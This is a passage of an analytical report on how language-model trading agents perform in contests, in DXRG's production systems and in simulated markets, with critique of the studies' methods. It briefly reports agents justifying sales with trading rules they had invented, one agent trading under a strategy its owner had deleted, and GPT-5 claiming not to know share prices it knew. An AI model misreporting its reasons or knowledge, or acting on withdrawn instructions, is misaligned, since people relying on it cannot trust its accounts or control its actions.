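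Forecasting earnings is a narrower task than managing a portfolio, but it can produce more evidence in the same time because each company's forecast is a separate test. The investment firm Intelligent Alpha asks ten models for such forecasts, and ThinkAdvisor reports that ChatGPT predicted the direction of earnings correctly 68% of the time in the fourth quarter of 2025. But if most companies' earnings moved in the same direction that quarter, a program that always predicted that direction might have scored as well.

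As of late November 2026, Alpha Arena's Season 2 had not started. Sina reports that Nof1 plans to focus the season on its own models, run the contest for longer, and make more controlled comparisons.

### The model or the agent around it

Most of these trials give every model the same tools and instructions, so they can't show how much the surrounding design matters. Agent Market Arena can, because it ran each model in several designs. InvestorAgent uses one model with a memory of past decisions. TradeAgent has several specialist agents debate each trade, and DeepFundAgent combines media and technical analysis with a memory of its past portfolios. HedgeFundAgent has sixteen specialists, some of them playing famous investors, who report to two managers. Their returns on Tesla were:

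| Design | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude Sonnet 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvestorAgent | 33.0% | 40.8% | 10.6% | 11.6% | 28.9% | 25.0% |
| DeepFundAgent | 13.9% | −5.5% | −8.0% | −15.4% | −7.0% | −4.4% |
| TradeAgent | −4.3% | −38.7% | 21.9% | −6.6% | −5.4% | −6.6% |
| HedgeFundAgent | −29.2% | −29.2% | −29.2% | −29.2% | −29.2% | −29.2% |

Qian and colleagues conclude that an agent's design matters more than its model. Average returns varied by 54 percentage points across the four designs but only 13 across the five models. The choice of model still mattered within TradeAgent, where changing it moved the return by 61 points.

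With HedgeFundAgent, all five models had identical returns, to a hundredth of a percentage point, on each of the four assets. Qian and colleagues credit its many specialists with evening out differences between models. But five models are unlikely to make equivalent decisions every day for two months, so fixed rules or a software fault may have determined the trades instead. If HedgeFundAgent is excluded, the designs' averages on Tesla span 32 points and the models' averages span 18, so the design still matters more, but by much less.

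The trial can't show which design is best. Tesla rose so much that any design inclined to buy would look good. HedgeFundAgent did worst on Tesla but gained 39.7% on Ethereum, more than twice the return from holding it.

Season 1.5 of Alpha Arena ran the same models under different instructions and limits. Grok 4.20 gained 12.1% across its four accounts, with 34.6% in its best account and an average of about 4.6% in the other three. Grok could see its rivals' results in the best account, which may have helped, but each condition had only one account, so luck could also explain the gap.

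Azhang argues that models need sophisticated software and data around them to have any chance of making money. He told Bloomberg that they research well but misjudge how much each signal matters, which leads to badly timed trades and wrong position sizes. His argument is plausible given the poor results, but neither season tested a more sophisticated system against a simple one. Azhang also has a commercial interest in it, since Nof1 is building a system for customers to create their own trading agents.

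### Delaying an agent's decisions

A trial too short to measure skill can still help show whether an agent uses current information. In *LiveTradeBench*, Yu and colleagues recalculated each agent's returns as if the agent had held its portfolio from k days earlier. With a two-day delay, for example, Wednesday's return comes from Monday's portfolio. Old portfolios should do worse than new ones if the agent reacts usefully to news, and about as well if its daily changes are random.

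The return with a delay of k days is:

r(t, k) = q(t−k) · [p(t+1) − p(t)] / [q(t−k) · p(t)]

Here q lists the quantities held and p lists the prices, and the dot means multiplying each quantity by its price and adding up the results. Yu and colleagues compounded these daily returns into a cumulative return, CR(k), and subtracted the return without a delay:

Δ(k) = CR(k) − CR(0)

A negative Δ means waiting reduced the return. The researchers tried delays of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 days and averaged the results across the 21 models. On Polymarket, returns fell by about two percentage points as the delay grew. In the stock market, a two-day delay raised returns by 0.03 points, practically no change.

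Yu and colleagues conclude that the agents' trades aren't random and depend on current market signals. The stock result is weak evidence for this, because an agent that never changed its portfolio would also have a Δ of zero. The agents may have made few important changes from day to day.

Longer delays also shorten the period being measured, because the published formula starts compounding k days later and ends it k days earlier. A 16-day delay covers only 18 of the 50 days. The average stock portfolio gained 3.6% over the whole trial, so at a steady pace it would gain about 1.3% in 18 days, and Δ would be −2.3 percentage points even if the delay itself did no harm. On Polymarket, where the average agent lost money, a shorter period would tend to reduce the loss and make Δ positive. This makes the fall there harder to attribute to the shorter period, although all 21 agents faced the same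 events. Using the same days for every delay would remove the problem.

Agents can react to current information without profiting from it. On October 13, most agents switched to betting on a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine after two seemingly relevant headlines, but the price barely moved. Four days later, they increased the bet after news of the Ukrainian president's visit to the White House, and the price rose. Even when the delayed-action test shows that an agent's latest portfolio did better than its old one, both may have lost money, as most of the Polymarket portfolios did.

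## Records of agents trading for customers

Customers give their trading agents many different instructions, whereas trading contests usually give a few models the same ones. Records of customers' agents can therefore show which settings and displays go with which trades. The largest such record covers two systems built and run by DX Research Group (DXRG), the company behind DX Terminal Pro. Barton and colleagues, who work at DXRG, describe it in their September 2026 paper, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*.

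### Two groups of agents

Customers of DX Terminal Pro, the 21-day memecoin contest, deposited 4,984 ether and withdrew 4,589, or 92%. The median return was only 0.492×, which seems to mean that the typical vault ended with about half its money, and 16.2% of vaults made a profit. The median may be so much lower than the total because a minority of vaults won much of what the others lost, or because large depositors left much of their ether untraded.

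The second system, DXAP, opened on June 8, 2026, and its record runs to August 15. Customers created between 500 and 599 agents, depending on which ones count, and about 100 were active at a time. The agents traded roughly 100 perpetual futures at live prices from the cryptocurrency exchange Hyperliquid. Most accounts held a simulated $10,000. Six of 19 users also traded real money, in positions of $14 to $2,000. If those 19 were all of DXAP's users, they created around 30 agents each on average, and one person's habits could have shaped many of them.

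### Perpetual futures and liquidation

Alpha Arena's first season also used perpetual futures, which have no expiry date to bring their price into line with the underlying asset's. *Fundamentals of Perpetual Futures* (2022) explains that exchanges instead use a funding rate, a regular payment between traders. When the contract costs more than the asset, traders with long positions pay those with short ones, which encourages selling and narrows the gap.

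According to Hyperliquid's *Funding*, the exchange collects these payments every hour. When the contract and the asset have the same price, a long position pays 0.00125% of its value per hour. If the contract costs 1% more than the asset, the rate is 0.95% per eight hours, so a trader with a $100,000 long position pays about $119 each hour.

In Hyperliquid's *Margining*, the money that a trader puts up is the initial margin, or $1,000 for a $5,000 position with leverage of 5. If losses reduce this money below a minimum, the maintenance margin, the exchange liquidates the position. Hyperliquid's *Liquidations* puts the minimum between 1.25% and 16.7% of the position's value, depending on the asset, and gives this formula for the price at which liquidation starts:

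liquidation price = P − s × (margin available / units held) / (1 − l × s)

P is the entry price, s is 1 for a long position and −1 for a short one, and l is the maintenance margin as a fraction. The margin available is the trader's margin minus the maintenance margin. If the $5,000 position consists of 50 units bought at $100 and l is 2.5%, the margin available is $1,000 − $125 = $875, or $17.50 per unit. The liquidation price is then 100 − 17.5 / 0.975, or $82.05. A fall of about 18% therefore triggers liquidation, with a loss of about $897.

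DXAP's simulator used a maintenance margin of only 0.4%, so it would have liquidated a position with leverage of 5 after a price fall of 19.7%. Barton and colleagues estimate that it liquidated positions about twice as late as Hyperliquid would. That estimate is about right under Hyperliquid's formula for a position at the highest leverage its asset allows. If that limit were 5, Hyperliquid would liquidate the position after a fall of 11.1%. For assets with limits of 20 or 40, the difference at leverage of 5 is small.

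The simulator also left out funding payments and slippage. The missing funding probably mattered little for most trades, because the median position in mid-August lasted about two hours. Funding for two hours at the basic rate cost a quarter of a basis point, compared with 11 basis points in trading fees for opening and closing a position. The paper does not estimate the slippage.

### Sliders and strategy text

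Both systems gave customers the same five sliders and a box for a written strategy. In DXAP, each step up the risk slider was associated with 0.425 more leverage, for a total difference in leverage of 1.7 between the lowest and highest settings. Lasting differences between agents accounted for 60% of the variation in leverage.

Barton and colleagues found that when customers named a leverage figure in the strategy text, the agents followed it closely, with a rank correlation of 0.84 between the leverage named and the leverage used. This doesn't fully support their conclusion that the operating layer determines behaviour more than anything in the strategy text.

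The systems also resolved conflicts between text and sliders differently. In DX Terminal Pro, agents on the lowest activity setting traded on 1.51% of turns, and on 3.95% when their owners' text urged them to trade, so the slider still limited their trading. In DXAP, the text routinely overrode the slider for trading frequency. Customers couldn't have known this from the sliders, since both systems had the same five. One DXAP agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy its owner had deleted, and was still citing that strategy three weeks later.

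Barton and colleagues' earlier paper on DX Terminal Pro reports that customers who gave concrete instructions, such as when to sell, made a profit 4.2 times as often as those who asked the agent to outperform or pick winners. Of the 87 customers who used the sliders and strategy box but never the chat, 41% made a profit. But customers chose how to give instructions, and those who wrote precise rules may also have known more about trading. The 2026 follow-up instead describes the 4.2 figure as a comparison with "the median".

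### Leverage and volatility

Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed DXAP positions into six equal groups by the asset's volatility over the 24 hours before the trade. Returns are in basis points.

| Group | Hourly volatility | Median leverage | Median position | Liquidation rate | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calmest | 30.8 | 5.0 | $3,500 | 0.7% | −10.6 |
| Second | 49.2 | 5.0 | $4,000 | 2.2% | −34.3 |
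| Third | 70.3 | 5.0 | $5,000 | 4.6% | −44.5 |
| Fourth | 93.9 | 5.0 | $5,140 | 3.9% | −49.0 |
| Fifth | 121.8 | 5.0 | $5,405 | 3.6% | −54.9 |
| Wildest | 175.2 | 5.0 | $5,000 | 4.3% | −98.2 |

Volatility was 5.7 times higher in the wildest group than in the calmest, but median leverage was the same in every group. To keep the risk per dollar of margin constant, as volatility scaling would, leverage in the wildest group should have been:

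5.0 × 30.8 / 175.2 ≈ 0.9

A position with $1,000 of margin and 5x leverage gains or loses about $15 on a typical hourly move in the calmest group and $88 in the most volatile.

An agent can also control its risk by putting less money into volatile assets while keeping the same leverage. These agents put in more, with the median position rising from $3,500 in calmer assets to $5,000 in more volatile ones. The typical hourly gain or loss on a position of that size rose from about $11 to $88.

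The record shows that neither the customers, the model nor the software adjusted for volatility. It doesn't show that the model is unable to, because an agent whose customer asked for leverage of 5 was following instructions when it used 5. A researcher could test the model alone by replaying the same decisions with a different volatility figure and no instruction about leverage.

Without liquidations, the median return fell from −8.5 basis points in the least volatile group of assets to −53.6 in the most volatile. Volatility rose 5.7-fold between these groups, and multiplying −8.5 by 5.7 gives about −48, so larger price moves could explain most of the drop. The worse returns in volatile assets therefore don't necessarily mean that agents chose those trades badly.

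### Liquidations and a failed remedy

Only 205 of the 6,400 positions ended in liquidation, but they produced 74% of the gross losses. Momentum agents set to the highest trading frequency accounted for 128 of the liquidations. Momentum strategies bet that recent price moves will continue. Nearly one in five of these agents' positions, which made up about 11% of the total, ended in liquidation, compared with about one in 70 of the rest. Momentum agents with lower frequency settings had no liquidations in 411 positions.

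Barton and colleagues attribute the risk to the configuration customers chose rather than to a series of bad decisions. The liquidations are too concentrated at the highest trading frequency to be an accident, but this doesn't prove that a lower slider setting would have prevented them, because customers who chose the highest frequency may also have asked for more aggressive trades.

DXRG tried to make agents more careful by requiring them to calculate and state how far the price could move before liquidation. The agents did this in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, but their position sizes did not change. For example, an agent could correctly write that an 18% fall would liquidate its position and still place the same order.

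Of the positions with the statement, 5.8% ended in liquidation, compared with 1.2% of those without it. Agents may have been more likely to make the statement before a risky trade, so the difference doesn't show that the statement caused the additional liquidations. Barton and colleagues suggest that it was a sign of aggressive intent. They recommend that the trading software set leverage according to volatility, but the record contains no test of that change.

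### The edge of the displayed list

On each turn, DXAP agents saw a list of nine assets: the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three with the highest volume. These made up 46.5% of the assets in which agents opened positions, compared with 8.9% expected from random choice. This gap alone doesn't show that the list influenced the agents, because a large price move might attract a trader even without the list.

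Barton and colleagues separated the two explanations with a regression discontinuity. Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik (2023), in *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs*, describe its ingredients as a score, a cutoff and a treatment that depends on which side of the cutoff the score falls. Cases just inside and just outside should be alike except for the treatment. If outcomes would otherwise change smoothly with the score, a jump at the cutoff measures the treatment's effect:

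effect = average outcome just inside the cutoff − average outcome just outside it

In DXAP, the score was an asset's rank among the gainers, and the treatment was appearing on the list. Suppose two coins rank third and fourth, with gains of 12.1% and 11.9%. An agent has little reason to prefer the third-ranked coin, but only that one appears on the list. Barton and colleagues found that agents chose assets just inside the cutoff 1.75 times as often as those just outside it (confidence interval 1.49 to 2.06). They found no statistically significant difference in market conditions between the two groups.

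However, ranks are a coarse score, and only three of them were on the list. Cattaneo and colleagues warn that the usual method of fitting curves on each side of the cutoff needs stronger assumptions when the score takes only a few values. A simpler comparison uses just the third and fourth ranks, which agents chose 290 and 160 times, a ratio of 1.81. Some of that gap would exist without the list if agents prefer bigger gainers. But even if each step down the ranking normally cut purchases by 10%, a ratio of about 1.6 would still be due to the list. This makes the causal reading convincing for DXAP, though the effect may be smaller in systems with longer lists or more search tools.

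People respond to such lists too. Barber, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns*, studied Robinhood's "Top Mover" list, which showed the 20 stocks with the largest price changes among companies worth more than $300 million. Users bought more of the large movers worth just over $300 million than of similar movers worth just under it. There was no such jump at $250 million, where the list had no cutoff. Ideally, the researchers would have compared the 20th and 21st stocks, but they didn't have Robinhood's rankings. DXRG had the rankings for its own list, so it could directly test the effect of just making the list.

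DXAP agents opened positions in assets that had risen more than 0.75% in the past hour 2.46 times as often as they would have by choosing at random from the available assets. Over the next four hours, these positions returned an average of −6.9 basis points, which is not statistically different from zero. The agents seem to have extrapolated from recent returns, as GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B did in forecasting tests.

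When many agents read the same market data, they can also buy the same asset at once. On March 1, 1,544 of DX Terminal Pro's 3,454 active vaults bought a token called FEET within one hour. The agents didn't communicate, but each purchase raised the volume and price that the others saw. Of the 908 vaults that bought on FEET's launch day, 82 still held it when DXRG measured the results, and 89% of those were losing money. The agents also shared one model and one prompt template, and Barton and colleagues don't claim to know how much each factor contributed to the simultaneous buying.

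### Gains that agents didn't keep

According to Barton and colleagues, DXAP agents kept almost none of the gains their positions reached. In 43.2% of positions, the price moved at least 3% in the agent's favour within 24 hours of opening. Of these positions, 49.3% closed at a loss, and only 13.3% kept at least half of their largest gain.

These figures exaggerate the agents' failure, because the 24-hour window continues after an agent closes its position. If an agent sells at a loss after two hours and the price peaks 18 hours later, the position still counts as one that reached a gain. In mid-August, half of the positions lasted about two hours or less.

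Positions also often reach a 3% gain at some point in a day without any skill on the trader's part. If prices moved at random with the volatilities in the table above, about 42% of positions would reach that gain, almost exactly the share that Barton and colleagues found. Nobody could have captured all of these gains, since a trader doesn't know in advance which peak will be the highest.

The evidence for automatic exits is better. Barton and colleagues recalculated every position as if the software had attached two orders when the agent opened it, one to close at a 2% loss and one to close at a 4% gain. A long position opened at $100 would close at $98 or $104. In the recalculation, the average result was 39 basis points higher per position. About 60% of the improvement came from avoiding liquidations, because with leverage of 5, a 2% loss closes the position when it has lost 10% of the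 margin.

The recalculation assumes that orders execute without slippage, but in a sudden fall, the order at $98 might sell for less. Even with that assumption, none of the 16 exit rules that DXRG tried made the agents profitable, and the best still lost 9.5 basis points per position. A software error also left 24 of 35 new positions without their protective order in one 48-hour period.

### Comparison with retail traders

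Barton and colleagues recalculated all fees at the same rate and found that DXAP's agents lost $217,000 between June 8 and July 26. Without fees, the agents would still have lost $148,000, so fees accounted for about a third of the loss.

The agents also did worse than a sample of individual traders on Hyperliquid with accounts of $1,000 to $100,000:

| Measure | DXAP agents | Retail traders |
|---|---|---|
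| Trades that made money, over four days | 41% | 50% |
| Median return per trade, over four days | −0.094% | +0.002% |
| Accounts in profit, over a week | 15% | 53% |
| Positions that were long | about 78% | about 60% |

The comparison of winning trades covers only 353 agent trades over four days. If those trades were independent, the standard error of the 41% win rate would be 2.6 percentage points, and the nine-point gap would be too large to attribute to chance. But trades on the same day aren't independent, and Barton and colleagues warn that ignoring this makes their error ranges about 2.5 times too narrow. With that correction, the standard error is about 6.5 points, so chance could explain the gap. The agents also bet on rising prices more often, which would have hurt them if the market fell that week.

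The retail traders came from Hyperliquid's leaderboard, so they may have been better than average. But they paid real trading costs, while most of the agents traded in a simulator that left some out. The overall losses of DXAP's agents are stronger evidence that they traded badly than this comparison is.

Choosing agents by their past results wouldn't have helped a customer. The correlation between agents' rankings in one period and the next was 0.018, practically zero. Luck also gave identical agents different results. When DXRG ran the same agent on schedules 15 minutes apart, one copy lost $88 and the other gained $21.

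### Replaying decisions with other models

DXRG replayed 416 recorded situations from seven days to test whether a different model would have made better decisions. It gave each model the same information and scored the models by regret, the difference between the result of a model's choice and the best result it could have achieved, as calculated afterwards.

The three models' average regret ranged from 263.3 to 264.4 basis points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Barton and colleagues call all three frontier models. Two were versions of Qwen3.7 and the other was Claude Fable 5, so the replay compares only two model families.

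The models' choices also ranked no better than random ones, scoring between 0.486 and 0.508 on a scale where 0.5 means chance. If none of the models can predict prices over these periods, they will tie on this test even if they differ greatly in other skills, such as reading company filings. These scores are a reason to doubt that buying a better model will improve short-term crypto trading, but they aren't evidence that the models are equally good analysts.

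The models differed in repeatability. In 280 situations where they had to trade, Fable changed the asset or direction across three attempts in 35% of cases, while the Qwen models did so in about 90% to 95%. The full replay cost $204 with Fable and $8 with Qwen3.7-plus. DXRG cites cost as one reason for using Qwen, which ran 86 of DXAP's 91 active agents on July 22. The rest of the DXAP record therefore mostly covers one model.

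### What outsiders can check

DXRG builds the software around a model, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that this software matters more than the model. Its reports of losses are easier to believe because they make its product look bad. Barton and colleagues also disclose that they retracted three earlier findings, including two about groups of agents that had seemed profitable.

A fix can also look better in the company's tests than in use. In tests before DX Terminal Pro's launch, agents often justified sales with trading rules they had invented. Barton and colleagues reported that changes to the prompt cut this from 57% of sales to 3%. In a later paper, they reported that invented rules appeared in 13.3% of trades at the start of the live contest and 6.1% after three weeks. The test figures cover only sales, so they aren't strictly comparable with the live ones, but agents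 were clearly still inventing rules.

Anyone can check DX Terminal Pro's trades on a public blockchain. For DXAP, DXRG has released only summary statistics, and no outside group has repeated the analysis of leverage, displayed lists or exits. Customers of either system may also differ from ordinary investors. A press release from DXRG (2026) advertised DX Terminal Pro as possibly "the most insane DeFi experiment ever conceived", which would mainly attract people willing to gamble. (DeFi, or decentralized finance, means financial services that run on blockchains.)

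The closest independent record covers different agents. In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) examined 11 crypto projects that raised money by selling tokens and held a pool of investments that an AI agent supposedly managed. Two of the three researchers work at Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm. The pools still had more than $30 million in unrealized gains, but the 925,323 token holders had lost a combined $191.7 million. This gap is possible because a token's price depends on what buyers will pay for it. At some projects, the tokens' total market value was more than 10,000 times that of the pool. The holders' losses are therefore poor evidence of how well the agents traded.

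It isn't certain that agents made the trades. In a separate survey of ten projects, only three traded pooled money, and the researchers couldn't confirm that any of them did so without human help. A blockchain shows which account placed an order, but not whether a model or a person decided on it. DXRG's internal logs link each trade to the model's input and output, so they could show whether its own agents made the decisions, but outsiders can't inspect DXAP's logs.

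## Simulated markets populated by models

DXRG's records show what agents bought but not whether they overpaid, because nobody knows what a memecoin is worth. In a simulated market, the experimenter sets the asset's value, so anyone can measure how far the price differs from that value. The models trade with one another, and their orders set the price.

Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams ran markets of this kind with human volunteers in 1988. Although the volunteers all knew what the asset would pay, they produced bubbles, in which the price climbed far above the asset's value and then crashed.

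### A share worth exactly 14

Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, ran a similar market with 14 language models. Each agent started with 100 units of cash and four shares. In every period, cash earned 5% interest and each share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, or 0.7 on average. A share is worth the amount of cash that would earn the same income:

value = expected dividend / interest rate = 0.7 / 0.05 = 14

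After 20 periods, the experimenters bought back every share for 14, which kept the value constant to the end. In the last period, a share brings in 14 + 0.7 = 14.7 on average, and 14 in cash grows to the same amount at 5% interest (14 × 1.05 = 14.7). An agent that pays 20 for a share earns 3.5% a period in dividends instead of 5% on its cash, so it should expect to lose money unless someone later pays more than 20.

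In each period, all trades took place at the price that let the most shares change hands. Suppose buyers will pay up to 16 each for three shares and up to 15 each for two more, while sellers will accept 13 or more each for two shares and 15 or more each for three more. The price is then 15, because all five shares can trade at 15, but only three can at 16 and only two at 13. Agents couldn't borrow money or sell shares they didn't own.

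Each agent also wrote notes for later use and forecast the price for the current period and two, five and ten periods ahead. Accurate forecasts earned a bonus. The instructions described the agent as rational and profit-maximizing, and stated that the share was always worth exactly 14.

### Which models produced bubbles

In the main experiment, 20 copies of one model traded with one another. The average price across all markets rose above 14 in the early periods and later fell back, but results varied greatly between models. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) gap between price and value for ten of them.

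| Model | Typical gap from 14 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.5 |
| Grok 3 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.2 |
| GPT-4o | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.7 |

DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3, the two most accurate models, may hardly have traded. Within each model, portfolio value did not vary between agents. If some agents had bought shares from others, the random dividends would have made their portfolios differ. When no orders match, the reported price is the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest offer, so bids at 13 and offers at 15 would give a perfectly accurate price of 14 without any trades.

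Qwen3-235B, the model behind DX Terminal Pro, also priced accurately here. Its DX Terminal Pro agents still rushed to buy FEET within an hour, so accurate pricing in a market with a stated value doesn't carry over to a market without one.

### Selling winners and holding losers

Many investors sell shares that have gained value and keep those that have lost value, although the price they paid has no bearing on what the shares will earn. Economists call this the disposition effect. Ouyang and Sui found that agents were 3.9 to 5.0 percentage points more likely to be net sellers when the price was above the average they had paid. After the researchers accounted for the agents' forecasts, the difference was 1.6 to 3.3 points.

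Some of this may be good trading. The researchers treated each agent's first four shares as bought at 14, which is also their true value. If an agent has bought no others, a gain means the shares are overpriced, so it should sell. Accounting for forecasts doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that expects the price to stay at 16 should still sell and earn 5% on cash instead of 4.4% in dividends. A cleaner test would compare agents in the same market and period that had paid different prices for their shares.

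Hashimoto, Takayanagi and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models*, tested whether the effect depends on context. They told each model that it had bought ten shares at 300 and had it choose between buying and selling, 100 times in each situation. GPT-4o sold in 97 trials when the price had risen to a new high, but in 85 when the shares were also at a gain and the price had fallen from an earlier peak. Qwen-2.5 7B sold about equally often in the two situations, in 86 and 87 trials.

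When their positions were at a loss, the models mostly bought more. GPT-4o did so in 90 trials when the price was at a new low and in 87 when it had partly recovered, while Qwen did so in 93 and 80 trials, respectively. Hashimoto and colleagues attribute these patterns to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. They think some models measure a loss from a past high or low as well as from the purchase price.

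The effect of the earlier peak on GPT-4o is convincing because the purchase price and the range of gains didn't change. The broader pattern of selling after gains and buying after losses is ambiguous. The purchase price was always 300, so every gain was also a price rise, and a model that predicted price reversals would trade the same way.

Hashimoto and colleagues also replaced up to five of the 1,000 rule-based traders in a simulated market with agents that used Llama 3.1 8B to choose between buying and selling. Fixed rules still set the price and size of each order. In the Japanese stock data they used for comparison, returns over the next ten days were about 0.7 percentage points lower when a price was 10% nearer its all-time high. The corresponding drop in the simulation was 1.3 points with five model-driven agents and almost zero without them. But each average comes from five runs,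 and the standard error of the 1.3-point estimate is about 0.85 points, so chance could explain the difference.

### From forecasts to bubbles

Ouyang and Sui's agents extrapolated from recent returns, as models do in single forecasts. When the latest return was 10 percentage points higher, they forecast a return 4.4 to 6.1 points higher over the longest horizon. Some of this extrapolation could be accurate, since prices may keep rising for a while in a market full of trend-followers. Running the same regression on the actual returns, as Gao and colleagues did, would show how much of the extrapolation was error.

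The agents also acted on their forecasts. When an agent's forecast return for the nearest period was 10 percentage points higher, it was 5.0 to 6.6 points more likely to be a net buyer in the next period. Ouyang and Sui consider this link much tighter than in people, whose portfolios respond weakly to their stated expectations. Their human evidence comes from investors' actual portfolios, so the two links aren't directly comparable. The answer format may also strengthen the link in agents, because an agent writes its forecasts just before its orders, and the forecasts are then part of the model's input when it generates the orders.

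Together, these habits can feed a bubble. A price rise leads to higher forecasts, which lead to more buying and another rise. Prices did tend to rise after periods in which bids exceeded offers.

To find out how agents justified paying too much, Ouyang and Sui had a DeepSeek model score the agents' notes from 0 to 1 for 20 kinds of reasoning. When the price was above 14, scores for planning to resell at a higher price were about 0.21 higher, and scores for following momentum were 0.18 higher. But the scoring prompt included the price, its relation to the true value and recent returns, so the DeepSeek model may have given the same words higher scores for speculation during a bubble. Hiding the prices from the model would remove this doubt.

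### Instructions that alter bubbles

Ouyang and Sui then instructed every agent in a market to strengthen or suppress one kind of reasoning. The results appear to be average market prices, although they present them as changes in the reasoning itself. The figures are far above 1 and share one benchmark, 16.96.

| Targeted reasoning | Price when strengthened | Price when suppressed |
|---|---|---|
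| Belief that "this time is different" | 22.53 | 14.91 |
| Following momentum | 22.28 | 15.44 |
| Buying to resell at a higher price | 22.02 | 15.44 |
| Extrapolation | 20.15 | 14.73 |
| Selling winners and holding losers | 15.22 | 16.45 |
| Loss aversion | 14.09 | 16.80 |

When agents weren't told to suppress or strengthen a bias, the share was overpriced by 2.96. Suppressing extrapolation cut this by 75%, to 0.73, while encouraging belief in a new era nearly tripled it, to 8.53. Strengthening a bias didn't always enlarge the bubble, since telling agents to be more loss-averse almost eliminated it.

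The instructions to avoid particular biases may work simply by reminding agents of the share's true value. Telling agents to avoid new-era thinking removed about two thirds of the overpricing, even though their notes had shown no more of that thinking during bubbles than at other times. The instruction against momentum also told agents to prioritize the constant fundamental value. A control group that received only the sentence "the share is worth 14" would show whether naming a bias has any further effect.

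Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could require such instructions in commercial trading agents. That would be harder in a real market, where nobody can tell an agent the correct price. Gao and colleagues' forecasting test also had no stated answer, and a warning against extrapolation reduced it by less than half.

### Agents with assigned strategies

Customers often give an agent a strategy rather than a goal. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) built a simulated market and gave each GPT-4o agent a role, such as value investor, momentum trader or market maker (a trader who offers to both buy and sell). Some roles were described in only a sentence or two. The agents kept to their roles as conditions changed, even when doing so lost money.

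Lopez-Lira also showed agents a series of prices from 0.1 to 3.5 times the share's value. Agents instructed to act as value investors tended to buy below the value and sell above it, whereas those instructed to act as momentum traders responded less to the value and more to recent prices. A short instruction can therefore make the same model trade in opposite ways. Following instructions is useful when the strategy is good, but a customer can't count on the agent to abandon a bad one.

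In two of the simulations, the expected dividend was 1.40 and the interest rate was 5%, so the share was worth 28. When the price started at 14, it rose towards 28. When it started at 56, it stayed far above 28 for all 15 rounds. Lopez-Lira suggests that the agents correct underpricing better than overpricing. However, two of the eight agents played optimists, who believed prices should be higher, and none played a pessimist. Agents also couldn't sell borrowed shares to bet on a fall. Repeating the test with two pessimists instead of two optimists would show whether the asymmetry comes from the model or from the roles.

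### Comparisons with people

In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran the market for 30 periods with models and with people, setting the share's value at 14 for both. In 19 human markets, the average price was typically about 21 away from that value. Each of the six models was tested in three markets of 20 copies, and the typical gap ranged from 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 5.1 for GPT-3.5. Grok-2 produced a small bubble and crash, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's agents traded the share well below its value.

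Henning and colleagues conclude that models trade more rationally than people and are poor substitutes for them in experiments. But the size of a model's bubble varies between studies. In their study, the typical gap was 0.9 for GPT-4o and 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In Ouyang and Sui's version, the gaps were 5.3 and 4.3. The two studies used different instructions and numbers of periods, and possibly different model versions.

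In *Machine Spirits* (2026), Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues compared 15 models with human results from 2008 in a market where six participants only forecast prices. The software set each price from their average forecast for the next period:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

In this market, the average dividend is 3 and the interest rate is 5%, so the asset's fundamental value is 60. The price is 60 if everyone forecasts 60, and 193 if everyone forecasts 200. Because the price ends up close to what everyone forecasts and participants earned points only for accuracy, an agent that keeps forecasting 60 during a bubble earns nothing. Forecasting high prices along with the others can therefore be sensible.

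People produced bubbles in five of six markets. Four models (o3, o3-mini, Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think) did so in every market, Qwen3-32B did so in 40% of its markets, and the other ten never did. Three of those ten, GPT-5 Mini and two Gemini models, traded at or very near 60. Qwen3-14B came closest to people overall, but its bubbles peaked after 6.6 periods, compared with 15.6 for people, and took longer to deflate.

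More reasoning didn't reliably bring prices closer to the asset's value. Bubbles formed in all 20 Qwen3-14B markets with reasoning mode on and in none of the 40 with it off. When Saxena and colleagues left reasoning off but told the model to look for accelerating trends, bubbles formed in 52% of markets. Reasoning seems to have helped this model extrapolate price trends, while more capable models worked out the asset's value.

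### Biases or remembered experiments

These results have two possible explanations. Models may have learned investors' habits from text about markets, in which case the habits should also appear in unfamiliar situations. Or they may recognize a famous experiment and reproduce its published result, which would be weak evidence of how they trade elsewhere.

Ouyang and Sui offer three arguments against simple imitation, though they don't claim to settle the question and none of the arguments is decisive. The first is that market-wide patterns emerged from many agents' interactions, but agents that each imitate a human trader would also produce human-like markets together. The second is that bubbles changed with the agents' instructions. However, Lopez-Lira found that models follow whatever role they are given, so this reveals little about where their uninstructed behaviour comes from. The third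 is that models differed widely, but that could be because some remember the experiment better.

Saxena and colleagues tested recognition by showing each model the instructions and asking which experiment they came from. Four models (o3, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4.1) identified the paper, and Gemini 2.5 Flash stated its main finding. Of these five, only o3 produced bubbles, compared with four of the ten models that showed no recognition. This is evidence against the idea that models were replaying the published bubbles. But memory could also prevent bubbles, since a model that has memorized the experiment may also have memorized that the right answer is 60. Models can also fail to report knowledge they have, as GPT-5 did when it claimed not to know share prices.

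Extrapolation has the strongest evidence of being a general tendency. It appears in plain forecasting tasks, and DXAP's agents favoured recent gainers in live cryptocurrency markets, which don't resemble the classic experiments. The evidence is weaker for the disposition effect and loss aversion. Hashimoto and colleagues' prompt told the model to behave as an investor and explain its emotions in detail, which is close to an instruction to act like a person. In *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026), a year-long simulation with S&P 500 stocks, agents switched between trading styles in ways that only partly matched behavioural-finance theory.

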